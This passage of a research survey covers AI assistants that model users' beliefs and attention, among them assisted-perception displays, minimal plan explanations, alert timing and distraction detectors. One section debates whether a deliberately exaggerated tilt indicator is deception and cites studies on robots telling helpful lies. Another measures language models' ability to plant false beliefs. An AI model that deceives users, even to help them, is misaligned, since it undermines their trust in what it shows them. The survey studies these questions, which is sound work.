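The assistant should choose the second display unless it is so much slower to read that the extra cost, multiplied by $\lambda$, exceeds 0.215.

The formula also penalizes a display that makes the pilot too confident. A display that raised the pilot's probability to 0.99 would leave a divergence of 0.144 nats. If the pilot became completely certain, the divergence would be infinite, because the pilot would have ruled out something the assistant still considers possible. But the formula measures error against the assistant's own belief, so an assistant that is wrong about the tilt will pick the display that best conveys its mistaken belief to the pilot.

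### Assisted Perception

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, worked out an early version of this approach in full and tested it on people. Their assistant sits between the user and the world. It receives the true observation $o_t$ (a camera image or an instrument reading, for example), updates its own belief, and shows the user a different observation $\tilde o_t$:

$$\tilde o_t = \arg\min_{\tilde o}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,b(s_t \mid o_{0:t}) \;\|\; \hat b_H(s_t \mid \tilde o_{0:t-1}, \tilde o)\,\big)$$

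The first belief is the assistant's own, based on everything that has actually happened. The second is its prediction of what the user will believe, based on everything the user has seen. Both also take the user's past actions into account. The designer limits what the assistant may show, rather than adding a separate penalty to the formula. For instance, an assistant that guides a blind person through a building might be allowed to name only one nearby object at a time, so it should pick a landmark visible from nowhere else.

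The assistant aims to make the user's beliefs accurate and leaves the choice of action to the user, so it doesn't need to know the user's goal while it is helping. Reddy and colleagues contrast this with a 2020 method by Bühler and Weisswange, which has to know the goal because it chooses observations that lead the user to the best action.

The assistant does need to know how the user misreads things. If nobody can tell it, it learns from the user's past mistakes:

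1. The user attempts a task while the assistant records what the user saw and did.
2. The assistant asks the user what they were trying to do.
3. It works out how a nearly perfect player would act in each possible state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$.
4. It looks for the bias $\theta$ that makes the user's recorded actions most probable.

In symbols, the last step is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \ln \sum_s \pi(a_t \mid s)\, b_\theta(s),$$

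where $b_\theta$ is what a user with bias $\theta$ would have believed at time $t$. This is inverse planning with the goal known and the user's way of perceiving unknown.

Suppose a spacecraft tilts by 10° on ten occasions and the pilot corrects it on four of them. A pilot who perceives the full 10° would correct it 90% of the time, and one who perceives only half of it, 50% of the time. The log probability of this record is $4\ln 0.9 + 6\ln 0.1 = -14.2$ for the first pilot and $10 \ln 0.5 = -6.9$ for the second. The assistant therefore concludes that the pilot perceives half the tilt, and displays 20° so that the pilot perceives 10°.

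Twelve people with an average age of 25 each performed four tasks. The researchers gave the assistant a model of the user's difficulty for the first two tasks, but the assistant had to learn the model for the other two. $F$ compares the effect of the assistance with the unexplained variation in the results, so larger values are stronger evidence of an effect when the numbers in parentheses are the same.

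| Task | Difficulty | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognizing handwritten digits** | The user sees one more row of pixels at each step | Showed the most informative rows first | 74.2% right, compared with 71.7% for rows in random order; $F(1, 5452) = 7.97$, $p < 0.01$ |
| **Driving in a video game** | The picture keeps freezing for a quarter of a second | Predicted the current view and showed that | Higher scores; $F(1, 11) = 41.01$, $p < 0.001$ |
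| **Finding a goal on a grid** | The user's map leaves out some objects | Mentioned objects that were on the map and had only one location | Faster progress to the goal; $F(1, 11) = 18.02$, $p < 0.01$ |
| **Landing a spacecraft in a video game** | Slight tilts are hard to notice | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Less tilt; $F(1, 11) = 6.30$, $p < 0.05$ |

In the grid task, an assistant that hadn't learned the bias kept mentioning objects that appeared in only one place but were missing from the user's map, so the user couldn't use the information. The trained assistant left them out. It had to pool data from several participants, because one person's moves were too noisy to learn from.

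The lander game is the most interesting of the four because nobody built the players' bias into it. Reddy and colleagues suspected that people land at unsafe angles because they underestimate a small tilt until it is too large for the thrusters to correct in time. The assistant could rotate a small indicator of the craft's tilt but couldn't change the picture of the craft. It learned a separate distortion for each player and turned the indicator further than the true angle. Players then kept the craft more level and reported that the tilt was easier to see.

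This is also the weakest of the four results. The assistant needed unassisted play to learn from, so everyone played ten unassisted rounds and then ten assisted ones, and practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers reply that performance improved sharply when the assistance began. They also acknowledge that they never measured what the players believed, so the exaggerated indicator may have made people react sooner without giving them a better idea of the angle.

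Beliefs could be measured only in simulated users. In a simulated house, a user who could take in one object at a time reached the goal in 73% of attempts when the assistant named visible objects at random, and in every attempt when it chose them by the formula. With the formula, the assistant tended to name showers and gym equipment instead of walls and floors. The probability that the user gave to their true position rose from roughly 0.18 to 0.49. The assistant knew exactly how the user formed beliefs, so these results show that the method works when the user model is right.

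Reddy and colleagues assume that a user's bias stays the same once the assistant starts helping. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), which cites their paper, studies how people's understanding changes with experience. Other researchers have since worked on problems that the 2020 method left open, including how long a message takes to say and what happens when the assistant holds the false belief.

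### Is a helpful false display deceptive?

The assistant only chose which true information to show in the digit and grid tasks, but in the lander game it deliberately showed a wrong angle.

One answer is that this is plainly deception. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning systems that explain themselves, reserves the word "lie" for cases where an agent communicates information it knows to be false. An indicator that shows 20° on a craft tilted by 10° fits that definition, whatever the pilot believes about the craft. The pilot also comes to believe, falsely, that the indicator matches the craft. Because the assistant adjusts the display to the pilot's bias, an instructor who reads the same display accurately will get the angle wrong.

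The opposite answer is that this display isn't deceptive, because it aims to produce a true belief. For the same reason, it isn't manipulation on Noggle's account, described earlier. People also accept distorting instruments when the distortion helps them, such as eyeglasses, which bend light so that a faulty eye forms a sharp image.

Both answers seem partly right, because the display deceives the pilot about the indicator but not about the craft. Telling the pilot about the exaggeration would remove most of the disagreement. Reddy and colleagues mention the warning on car side mirrors that objects may be closer than they appear. A label reading "tilt × 2" would likewise make the display accurate on its stated scale. The pilot might start to correct for the exaggeration, and the assistant would then have to learn the bias again, but that is a modest drawback of being open.

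People disagree about whether helpful falsehoods are acceptable. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people to imagine searching a building for survivors after an earthquake. In one scenario, a searcher falsely reports that an area is clear so that a teammate will search elsewhere and the team will work faster. Opinions were polarized, and it hardly mattered whether a human or a robot told the lie. Participants were more accepting of a white lie that simplified an explanation. About 60% approved when the teammate being misled was a robot. If the teammate was likely to find out, approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot.

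Unlike the lander display, these lies leave the teammate with a false belief about the building. The survey therefore shows how people judge falsehoods that improve results, but not how they would judge one that improves beliefs.

### The shortest explanation that works

An assistant can often reach its target with a few true facts. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, consider a robot whose plan looks strange to the person watching it. The robot's model of the task, $\mathcal{M}^R$, differs from the person's model, $\mathcal{M}^H$, and the plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest one in the first but not in the second. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of corrections that turns the person's model into a new one, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$. The robot looks for the smallest set that makes its plan the cheapest:

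$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}})$ is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and $C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$ is the cost of the best plan in that model. In terms of the general rule, the target is a state in which the plan makes sense to the person, and the cost is the number of facts they have to learn.

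Their example is a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to carry a block to another room. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives over and puts the block down. The person expected it to pick up the block and drive, so tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. Their models differ in three ways:

- The robot can't drive until it has tucked in its arm.
- It also can't drive until it has lowered its body.
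- Tucking in the arm lowers the body automatically.

Telling the person the first fact is enough. They then know that driving requires a tucked arm, so the robot's four steps are the shortest plan in their model too. Telling them only the second fact would make things worse, because they would expect a separate step for lowering the body and think the robot had forgotten it.

A search program finds such an explanation by starting from the person's model and trying single corrections, then combinations, until the plan is optimal in the corrected model. Every correction has to agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out in the 2018 paper that without this requirement, the robot could sometimes find a shorter explanation that is false.

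The shortest explanation can fail later. If the person learns the second fact but not the third, the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. For the Fetch, a monotonic explanation takes two facts, such as the first and the third. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also raises the moral objection that minimal explanations may be lies by omission, because they can stay short by relying on false beliefs the listener still holds. The longer explanation is probably better for a person who will drive the robot every day.

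The 2017 method assumes that the robot knows the person's model completely and that the person plans as well as the robot does. The researchers tested how efficiently the program found explanations but did not test whether people understood them.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, drop the assumption that the robot knows the person's model. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. The user asks a question such as why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", and a language model compares the question with the robot's records in four steps:

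1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Is the action in fact available right now?
3. Has the robot located such an object in the room?
4. Is some condition for the action missing, such as an open door?

The robot bases its explanation on the first step that reveals a mismatch. For example, if the cup is missing from its map of the room, the robot explains that it hasn't found one. It doesn't need a full account of what the user believes, because it can infer the relevant belief from the question.

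The user can also correct the robot. When it explains that it can't put something in the microwave because the door is closed, the user may answer, "But the microwave is open!" The robot then changes its record. The robot's cameras make mistakes, and it would keep repeating them if it only ever corrected the user. But because it accepts the user's word about the door, its record will be wrong if the user is mistaken. When the robot hasn't found an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

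Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained missing objects every time and missing conditions 78.8% of the time, and 78.1% of its suggestions for finding an object were right. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. With a dictionary of such names, accuracy on missing conditions rose to 92.4%. A model that saw only the camera image did considerably worse on all three measures. The researchers have not yet tested the system with users, so it isn't known whether the explanations help them.

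### What the assistant can leave unsaid

An explanation can be shorter still if the listener can fill in the rest. Someone who knows that drone 3 has a weak battery will understand "battery low" without hearing which drone it is. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether people will do this for a machine. The underlying theory scores an utterance $u$ about a problem $p$ by how well the listener would understand it, minus what it costs to say:

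$$\text{score}(u) = \ln L(p \mid u) - C(u)$$

$L(p \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener thinks of $p$ on hearing $u$, which depends on what they already expect. Suppose that "battery low" could refer to any of four drones, that a user with a warning about drone 3 would understand it with probability 0.95, and that a user without one could only guess. In the study, short alerts lasted about 1.7 seconds and full alerts about 2.8. If each second subtracts 0.1 from an alert's score, the scores are as follows.

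| Alert | User who expects trouble with drone 3 | User who expects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **"Battery low"** | $\ln 0.95 - 0.17 = -0.22$ | $\ln 0.25 - 0.17 = -1.56$ |
| **"Drone 3, battery low"** | $\ln 1 - 0.28 = -0.28$ | $\ln 1 - 0.28 = -0.28$ |

The short alert is better for the first user and much worse for the second. The planner in the study also looks ahead, choosing a whole sequence of alerts because time saved on one problem can be used on the next.

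In the experiment, 114 people watched 24 changing numbers for four drones and clicked on any number that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Beforehand, the researchers told participants about either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. One group heard alerts from the planner. The other heard a full description of each problem, in the order it arose, until the assistant ran out of speaking time and could only beep.

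People with the planner caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% in the other group. The benefit came mainly in scenes where they knew little in advance (86.0% compared with 74.5%). When they already knew most of the problems, the difference (85.7% compared with 82.4%) was not significant. The planner concentrated on problems that participants hadn't heard about, giving an alert for 94.1% of them, while the full alerts covered 38.3%.

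Participants coped well with the short alerts, clicking on a correct number by the end of the scene after 95.3% of them, compared with 97.9% of the planner's full alerts. The 95.3% somewhat overstates their success, because it counts a click on any problem the alert could have meant. When a short alert fitted two problems, people caught both 70% of the time. Still, their first click was right 92.7% of the time, compared with only 29.0% if they had relied on the words alone, so they were clearly using what they already knew. They took 620 milliseconds longer to respond after a short alert ended, but short alerts ended sooner, so they were about 520 milliseconds faster overall.

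The planner's formal aim was to make participants' beliefs accurate, but after each scene the two groups were about equally accurate when asked which numbers had become critical ($p = 0.55$). The benefit appeared in participants' actions. Das and colleagues can't tell whether participants formed the right beliefs and forgot them, or reacted correctly without ever understanding the scene as a whole. One participant wrote that each problem was forgotten as the next came up. Forgetting is acceptable when a warning matters for only five seconds, but an operator who has to brief the next shift would need to remember what happened.

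The planner also chose different problems and different moments, so the study doesn't show that brevity alone caused the improvement. It had exact information about what each person had been told, an advantage no ordinary assistant has. Some people also dislike having to fill in the gaps. One wrote that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down".

### Telling people that something has changed

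A false belief about where something is seems easy to correct, because the assistant only has to say that it has moved. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, studied how people judge a robot that does this. In an online simulation, 110 people worked with a robot that put away a teddy bear and a ball. Participants saw where the toys were, then fog covered the room and someone swapped them. Each person told the robot which side to start on and met one of four versions of it:

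- The first version said that someone had moved the toys, and asked whether to pick up this one or go to the other.
- The second said that someone had moved the toys and carried on without asking.
- The third went where the person had chosen and announced that it was picking up the object they had suggested.
- The fourth went to the other side and said only that it was picking up the object.

People rated the first two versions higher for transparency, a score that combined how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it behaved as they expected. They also rated these versions higher for helping them understand what had changed. The question in the first version made no significant difference to either rating. Trust differed significantly only between the second and fourth versions. The results did not confirm the researchers' expectation that people would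 trust the most transparent robot most.

Besides not pointing out the mistake, the third version claimed to be picking up the suggested object when the toys had changed places, so part of the difference may reflect the harm done by a misleading statement. The results are also all ratings, and nobody asked participants afterward where the toys were. The study therefore shows that people appreciate a robot that points out their mistakes, but it does not directly measure how often this corrects them.

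### Changing beliefs by acting

An assistant can also change what people believe by changing what they see. For example, someone can let a friend know that a flight is late by leaving the departures page open on the screen. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls the ability to plan interventions on other people's mental states "planning theory of mind". In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this without talking to anyone.

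Their test, NCP-ExploreToM, turns the usual false-belief story around. Instead of reading what happened and answering questions, the model gets a list of beliefs to bring about and has to move people and objects between rooms until the characters hold them. One goal is for Olivia to believe that the laptop is in the break room while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in the reception. The solution takes three steps:

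1. Bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she is away.

Harder goals combine several beliefs or concern what one character thinks another believes. Six models attempted all 600 tasks, which were set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people attempted 15 tasks each, using a click-and-drag picture of the rooms. For every task, the models also answered ordinary questions about a story in which the characters came to hold the same beliefs. The table gives success rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief and omits two older models that failed nearly all of them.

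| Model | Answered every question about the beliefs | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Three of these models were much better at understanding the beliefs than at producing them. Similarly, models in BASIS were better at inferring a user's mistake than at using what they inferred. GPT-5 had no such gap and was the only model to outperform the people. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

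Both models and people found it easier to bring about true beliefs than false ones. A character only has to see the right thing to form a true belief, but creating a false one also requires keeping the truth out of sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-sixth as high for false beliefs as for true ones. Slater and colleagues find this encouraging because most help involves true beliefs and most deception involves false ones. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model, so it may be a temporary limitation rather than a safeguard.

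Real users may not behave like the characters in these tasks, who go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they see. A user may refuse to move, look away at the wrong moment, or wonder why the assistant has put a particular object in front of them.

Users can also learn about the assistant itself from its actions. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot shares control of a movement with a person, guesses which object the person is reaching for, and moves in a way that reveals its guess. If a cup and a bowl stand side by side, for instance, the robot's arm might swing out early toward the cup, so that the person can see the guess and steer away if they wanted the bowl.

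## Estimating attention and deciding when to step in

To decide whether to speak now, later or not at all, an assistant needs to estimate what the user is attending to and how much more they can take in. Even a helpful message can be badly timed. For example, a programmer keeping track of six variables may forget them all while reading a note about environments.

### What the signals show

Sensors measure attention and mental load only indirectly, by recording signals that often accompany them but can also have other causes.

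| Evidence | What it can show | What else can produce the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Gaze and pupils** | Where the eyes point; wider pupils often accompany mental effort | Looking without noticing; a darker room |
| **Screen activity** | Which program, page or document is open | A video site that serves for both study and leisure |
| **Typing** | Pauses, corrections and changes of speed | Careful thought, a phone call, a new keyboard |
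| **Heart rate and sweat** | Bodily arousal, which can rise with effort | Exercise, coffee, worry |
| **Brain signals from the scalp** | Changes in rhythm that accompany memory load and fatigue | Blinks, jaw movements, a loose sensor |

Laboratory accuracy is a poor guide to how well these signals work at an ordinary desk, where researchers can't control the light, the task or how much people move. Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel point out in *Balancing the Mental Load* (2026) that mental load also depends on mood, fatigue, stress and familiarity with the task. An assistant can't tell from a fast heartbeat alone whether the programmer is struggling with an error or is late for a meeting.

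Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the ban on manipulation described earlier, also prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behavior. Its introductory text lists happiness, anger and excitement among the emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Neither list mentions attention or mental load. A webcam program that labels an employee angry is therefore banned unless an exception applies. A program that only compares an employee's screen with their stated task probably isn't, because it uses no biometric data. It is less clear whether the ban covers a heart monitor that estimates mental load.

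### Comparing the screen with a stated intention

Screen activity is easier to check than body signals, because people can look at a recorded screen later and judge whether the program read it correctly. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, used it to build the Intent Assistant, a Mac program that watches for distraction. The user types an intention, such as "study", and the program asks two short questions to make it more specific. A language model then lists ten activities that would fit the intention. During the session, the program works as follows:

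1. Every two seconds, it gives the model a screenshot, the name of the active application and any web address.
2. The model returns a distraction score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as off task.
3. If the user stays off task for four seconds, the program shows a polite notice, and repeats it every 30 seconds. When the user returns to the task, it praises them.
4. The user can mark a notice as wrong. The model then works out why and adds a correction to its own instructions.

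The target here is the user's stated goal, so the program also accepts "resting while watching YouTube" and treats work messages as the distraction.

In a three-week study, 22 students and job seekers who had reported at least moderate distraction used three programs for a week each, in random order. The programs were the Intent Assistant, one that asked users for an intention and repeated it every 25 minutes, and one that only recorded activity.

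| | Intent Assistant | Simple reminder | Recording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of time off task, as estimated by the model** | 10.4% | 16.6% | not available |
| **Users' rating of how well they kept to their intention (1 to 5)** | 4.44 | 4.23 | not asked |
| **Users' rating of their concentration (1 to 5)** | 3.74 | 3.34 | 2.90 |
| **Freedom from disruption (1 to 5)** | 3.09 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

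The assistant seems to have helped people focus, but the drop in time off task may overstate how much. The same kind of detector that sent the notices also scored the results. The detector could use the user's answers and corrections to recognize legitimate work during the assistant's week, but not during the reminder week, so part of the drop could come from better scoring. Users' ratings avoid this problem and show smaller gains. The gain in concentration over the simple reminder was barely significant ($p = 0.045$). Stating an intention and being reminded of it also seems to help, since users rated their concentration higher with the reminder than with recording alone.

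False alarms were common. Users marked 50 of the 161 notices they rated (31%) as wrong. This is only a rough false-alarm rate, because users chose which notices to rate and could also rate the praise.

Choi and colleagues also labeled 1,320 moments from the study by hand. The detector agreed with them 89.9% of the time, which sounds high. But if people were off task about a tenth of the time, a program that never detected any distraction would do just as well. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the detector's success on off-task and on-task moments, and this was 81.5%. If people were off task exactly 10% of the time, the two figures together would mean that the detector caught 71% of off-task moments and wrongly flagged 8% of on-task ones. Since on-task moments are nine times as common, about half of all its flags would be wrong:

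$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.08}{0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.71} \approx 0.50$$

The four-second rule probably removes some of these before the user sees a notice, but any detector of rare events will produce many false alarms unless it is very accurate. This helps explain the low score for freedom from disruption. In interviews, 41% of participants complained that the assistant broke their flow or added to their load.

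### Following a task through a headset

An assistant for physical tasks can't read a screen, so it has to work from what the user sees and does. *Satori* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is one such assistant for an augmented-reality headset, which displays text and pictures over the user's view of the room. It uses the belief-desire-intention model, a standard way to describe an agent by what it thinks is true, what it wants and what it has committed to doing next. Here the desire is a task such as making coffee, and the intention is the next step, such as grinding the beans.

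The hard part is knowing when a step is over. Satori divides each step into checkpoints and uses vision models to check the camera images for whether the user has reached them all. A language model keeps predicting the next step in the background so that the instructions are ready when the current step ends, which removes a delay of about three seconds. Before showing the next instructions, Satori asks the user to confirm that it has understood correctly.

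Sixteen people aged 21 to 27 used Satori and a comparison system to arrange flowers, set up a games console, clean a room and make coffee. Professional designers had prepared the comparison system's guidance for these tasks. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Satori 5.97 for appearing at the right moment and the comparison system 5.53. The difference was not significant, but a further test indicated that Satori was no more than half a point worse. After reviewing recordings of the sessions, the researchers judged 81.69% of Satori's guidance to be well timed, ranging from 75% for making coffee to 94% for arranging flowers.

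Mistimed guidance usually appeared or disappeared a few seconds early or late, and the confirmation step caught many errors. When Satori predicted the wrong step, some participants carried on and checked now and then whether it had caught up. People may not tolerate such errors in tasks where a few seconds matter.

Satori is much weaker at inferring beliefs. It answered 66.5% of questions correctly on an existing test of scene understanding, and scored 57.9% on recognizing the relevant objects and their locations in the researchers' own videos. Both tests measure how well it understands a scene, which is narrower than inferring what a person believes. Satori approximates a person's beliefs from what is in view and which steps are complete. Unlike Kolb and colleagues' robot, it doesn't keep a separate record of where the person thinks things are, so it would have trouble noticing that someone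 is looking for the coffee filter in the wrong drawer.

### Adapting to how much a person can hold in mind

An assistant can also estimate mental capacity from a person's mistakes. Van Sinttruije and colleagues tested this in a bomb-defusal game. In each of 12 rounds, an agent chooses how many wires to include in a sequence and tells the player the sequence. The player uses it to solve a puzzle, and the game then tests whether the player remembers it.

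A POMDP models the choice of how many wires to give the player. The hidden state is the number of wires the player can currently remember, from 3 to 10, and the agent observes only whether each answer is right. It earns 100 points for matching the player's capacity, loses 50 for giving too many wires, and loses 10 for giving too few.

Suppose the agent starts with equal probabilities for all eight capacities, so the probability that the player can remember at least six wires is 5/8, or 0.625. The model allows a 10% chance that an answer gives the wrong impression. If the agent gives six wires and the player answers correctly, then

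$$P(\text{capacity} \ge 6 \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{0.625 \times 0.9}{0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.1} = 0.94.$$

After a wrong answer, the probability falls to 0.16. In the model, capacity tends to grow with practice in the early rounds, drop when the game becomes stressful halfway through, and decline with fatigue near the end.

The study split 120 participants into three equal groups. One group played with this POMDP agent, and another with a version whose settings had been adjusted using data from earlier players. The third played with a comparison agent that added a wire after each correct answer and removed one after two failures in a row. Players made significantly fewer errors with either POMDP agent than with the comparison agent, although all three agents gave about the same number of wires on average. Adjusting the settings brought no significant improvement.

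In the researchers' statistical model, players with the original POMDP agent were less likely than the comparison group to answer correctly in the first five rounds, but more likely to do so afterward. If an assistant works with a user only briefly, its estimate may never become useful. It was also easy to cause fewer errors than the comparison agent, which kept adding wires until people failed.

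This method suits tasks that produce a right or wrong answer every minute or two. A programmer reading unfamiliar code may produce no such answers for half an hour, so an assistant would have to rely on weaker evidence.

### When help is worth the interruption

An assistant that knows the user's load must still decide whether to speak. Horvitz derived a rule for this from decision theory in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could open the calendar unasked.

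Let $p$ be the probability that the user needs the help. There are four possible outcomes, since the assistant either acts ($A$) or doesn't ($\neg A$), and the user either has the need ($G$) or doesn't ($\neg G$). If $u$ is the value of each outcome to the user, the expected values are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{act:}\quad & p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G) \\
\text{stay silent:}\quad & p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G).
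\end{aligned}
$$

Setting the two equal gives the threshold $p^*$ above which the assistant should act:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{\big[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)\big] + \big[u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)\big]}$$

A simple case makes this easier to use. Suppose needed help saves the user $B$ minutes, and any interruption costs $C$ minutes whether or not the help was needed. If silence counts as zero, needed help is worth $B - C$ and unneeded help is worth $-C$. The threshold becomes

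$$p^* = \frac{C}{C + (B - C)} = \frac{C}{B}.$$

The assistant should speak when $pB > C$, where $p$ is the probability that the user needs the help, $B$ is the benefit if they do, and $C$ is the harm from interrupting. Suppose a note about environments would save a stuck programmer 10 minutes. If an interruption would lose them 2 minutes, the assistant should speak when $p$ is above 0.2. If they are deep in another problem and would need 6 minutes to get back into it, $p$ must be above 0.6. An assistant that estimates $p$ at 0.4 should speak in the first case and stay silent in the second.

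With the same numbers, an estimate of mental load can change the decision only when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.6. Below that range, the assistant should stay silent under either load, and above it, the assistant should speak under either. Suppose $p$ is 0.4 and light and heavy load are equally likely. Without an estimate, an interruption would lose the user 4 minutes on average, which equals the expected benefit, so speaking gains nothing. With a perfect estimate, the assistant would speak only under light load, for a net gain of 2 minutes half the time, or 1 minute on average. That gain may not justify a heart monitor that the user has to charge and wear every day.

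Horvitz also considers asking the user first. Suppose a short question costs half a minute if the user doesn't need help. If they do, the question and the help together are worth 7 minutes, compared with 8 for helping at once. The expected values in minutes are then

$$\text{ask: } 7p - 0.5(1-p), \qquad \text{help at once: } 8p - 2(1-p).$$

Under light load, the assistant should stay silent when $p$ is below about 0.07, ask when it is between 0.07 and 0.6, and help at once when it is above 0.6. LookOut chose among these options in the same way, and users could set the two thresholds. If a user ignored its question, LookOut withdrew after a wait that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help.

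Waiting is another option. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut delayed its offer according to the length of the message. But help can lose value in the meantime. If it loses $\ell$ minutes of benefit for each minute of delay, and the cost of interrupting falls from $C_0$ now to $C_t$ after $t$ minutes, waiting is better than speaking now when

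$$C_0 - C_t > p\,\ell\,t.$$

Suppose the programmer will reach a natural break in five minutes, when an interruption will take 2 minutes of their time instead of 6, and $p$ is 0.8. If the help loses half a minute of value for each minute of delay, the assistant should wait, because the expected loss is 2 minutes and waiting saves 4. The assistant should speak now if the help loses 2 minutes of value for each minute of delay, for example because the programmer is writing code that they will have to undo.

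Horvitz's paper derives the rule but doesn't test whether people work better under it. In practice, a designer has to guess most of the benefits and drawbacks, but the rule is still useful because it shows which guesses matter.

### Waiting until a false belief gets in the way

The MindHelper robot described at the start uses a stricter rule and stays silent about David's false belief until the belief stops him from finding the apple. Zhang and colleagues built a system for this called MindClaw. When a person is wrong about where an object is, the robot considers whether the person is stuck, and does nothing if they aren't.

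MindClaw stayed silent in 99.90% of the cases that needed no help. In the detailed results, it stepped in on time in 35.71% of the cases that needed it, slightly below the summary figure given earlier. The other models also did well at staying silent, but mostly because they hardly ever acted. One of them, OneThinker, stayed silent in every case and still scored 50 out of 100 on the researchers' combined measure, which averages success at silence and success at stepping in. MindClaw scored 67.81. Without its record of each person's beliefs, MindClaw completed none of the tasks.

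These results come from simulated people, so they don't measure whether real people would feel interrupted or neglected. Waiting until someone is stuck avoids irritating them with corrections they don't need, since many false beliefs never matter. For example, David's false belief about the apple doesn't matter if he never wants one.

The case for speaking is much stronger once a person sets off to get something. The kitchen robot in the earlier example could reach a probability of 0.58 that the person was wrong about the apple before they had opened a cupboard. If "the apple is in the fridge" takes 5 seconds to hear and would save a minute of searching, speaking is worthwhile when that probability is above 5/60, or about 0.08, so the robot should speak as soon as the person starts walking. Waiting until it is almost certain that the person needs help makes sense only if interrupting does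 nearly as much harm as the help would do good, or if little is lost by waiting.

Some false beliefs also cause harm without first causing the user any difficulty. A programmer who thinks nothing uses an old environment can delete it without trouble, and discovers the mistake only when another program fails. A person who thinks the stove is off can leave the house just as easily. An assistant that waits for signs of difficulty would speak too late in both cases.

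An assistant that helps early has less evidence to go on. On videos of everyday tasks, Satori correctly identified 63% of actions as they began, but only 40% when it had to predict them three seconds ahead. Acting on a wrong guess can also undo much of the benefit of helping, as happened when MindZero's helper committed too soon. Early interventions should therefore be easy to ignore. If the person wanted biscuits, a remark about the fridge wastes a few seconds, but a robot that crosses the room and hands them an apple gets in their way.

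### Timing help for programmers

Studies of real users suggest that timing strongly affects whether people accept help. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites a two-week study of 18 people, who accepted suggestions at moments they considered appropriate, such as after expressing frustration, three times as often as they accepted identical suggestions in the middle of a task. But this comparison is partly circular, because people may call a moment appropriate when they like the suggestion.

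Studies of programmers record what happened just before each offer, which is easier to observe. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) studied an AI agent that made 398 unrequested offers of help. Programmers engaged with 53.3% of them, for example by replying or adapting the suggested code. They ignored or missed 34.7%, and 12.1% disrupted their work. Engagement was highest after a change to several lines (73.1%), after the programmer wrote a comment in the code (69.2%) and after the program ran (66.7%). In the package case, just after a run would be a good time to offer help, because the "module not found" error appears then. Comments were a less reliable signal than the 69.2% suggests, because programmers used them for different purposes and the agent sometimes misread what they wanted.

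In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days of their normal work. They added an assistant to a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the four researchers work. The assistant offered advice on code quality when a developer wrote an unclear request to the AI, rejected an AI edit, or made a commit, which records a finished set of changes. The researchers had added the advice at commits after developers who tried an early version asked for it. One explained, "I separate writing code and optimizing it."

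Across 229 offers, developers engaged with 52% of those made at workflow boundaries, such as a commit, and dismissed 62% of those made mid-task, such as after a rejected edit. They took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions, compared with 101.4 seconds for answers they had asked for.

Timing probably explains only part of these differences. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, while after a rejected edit it offered more help to a developer who had just declined it. The offer after a commit was also the only one that appeared as a pop-up in the corner of the screen. Reading times may also differ because developers ask for help with harder problems than the ones an assistant raises unprompted. Neither result shows that the developers wrote better code.

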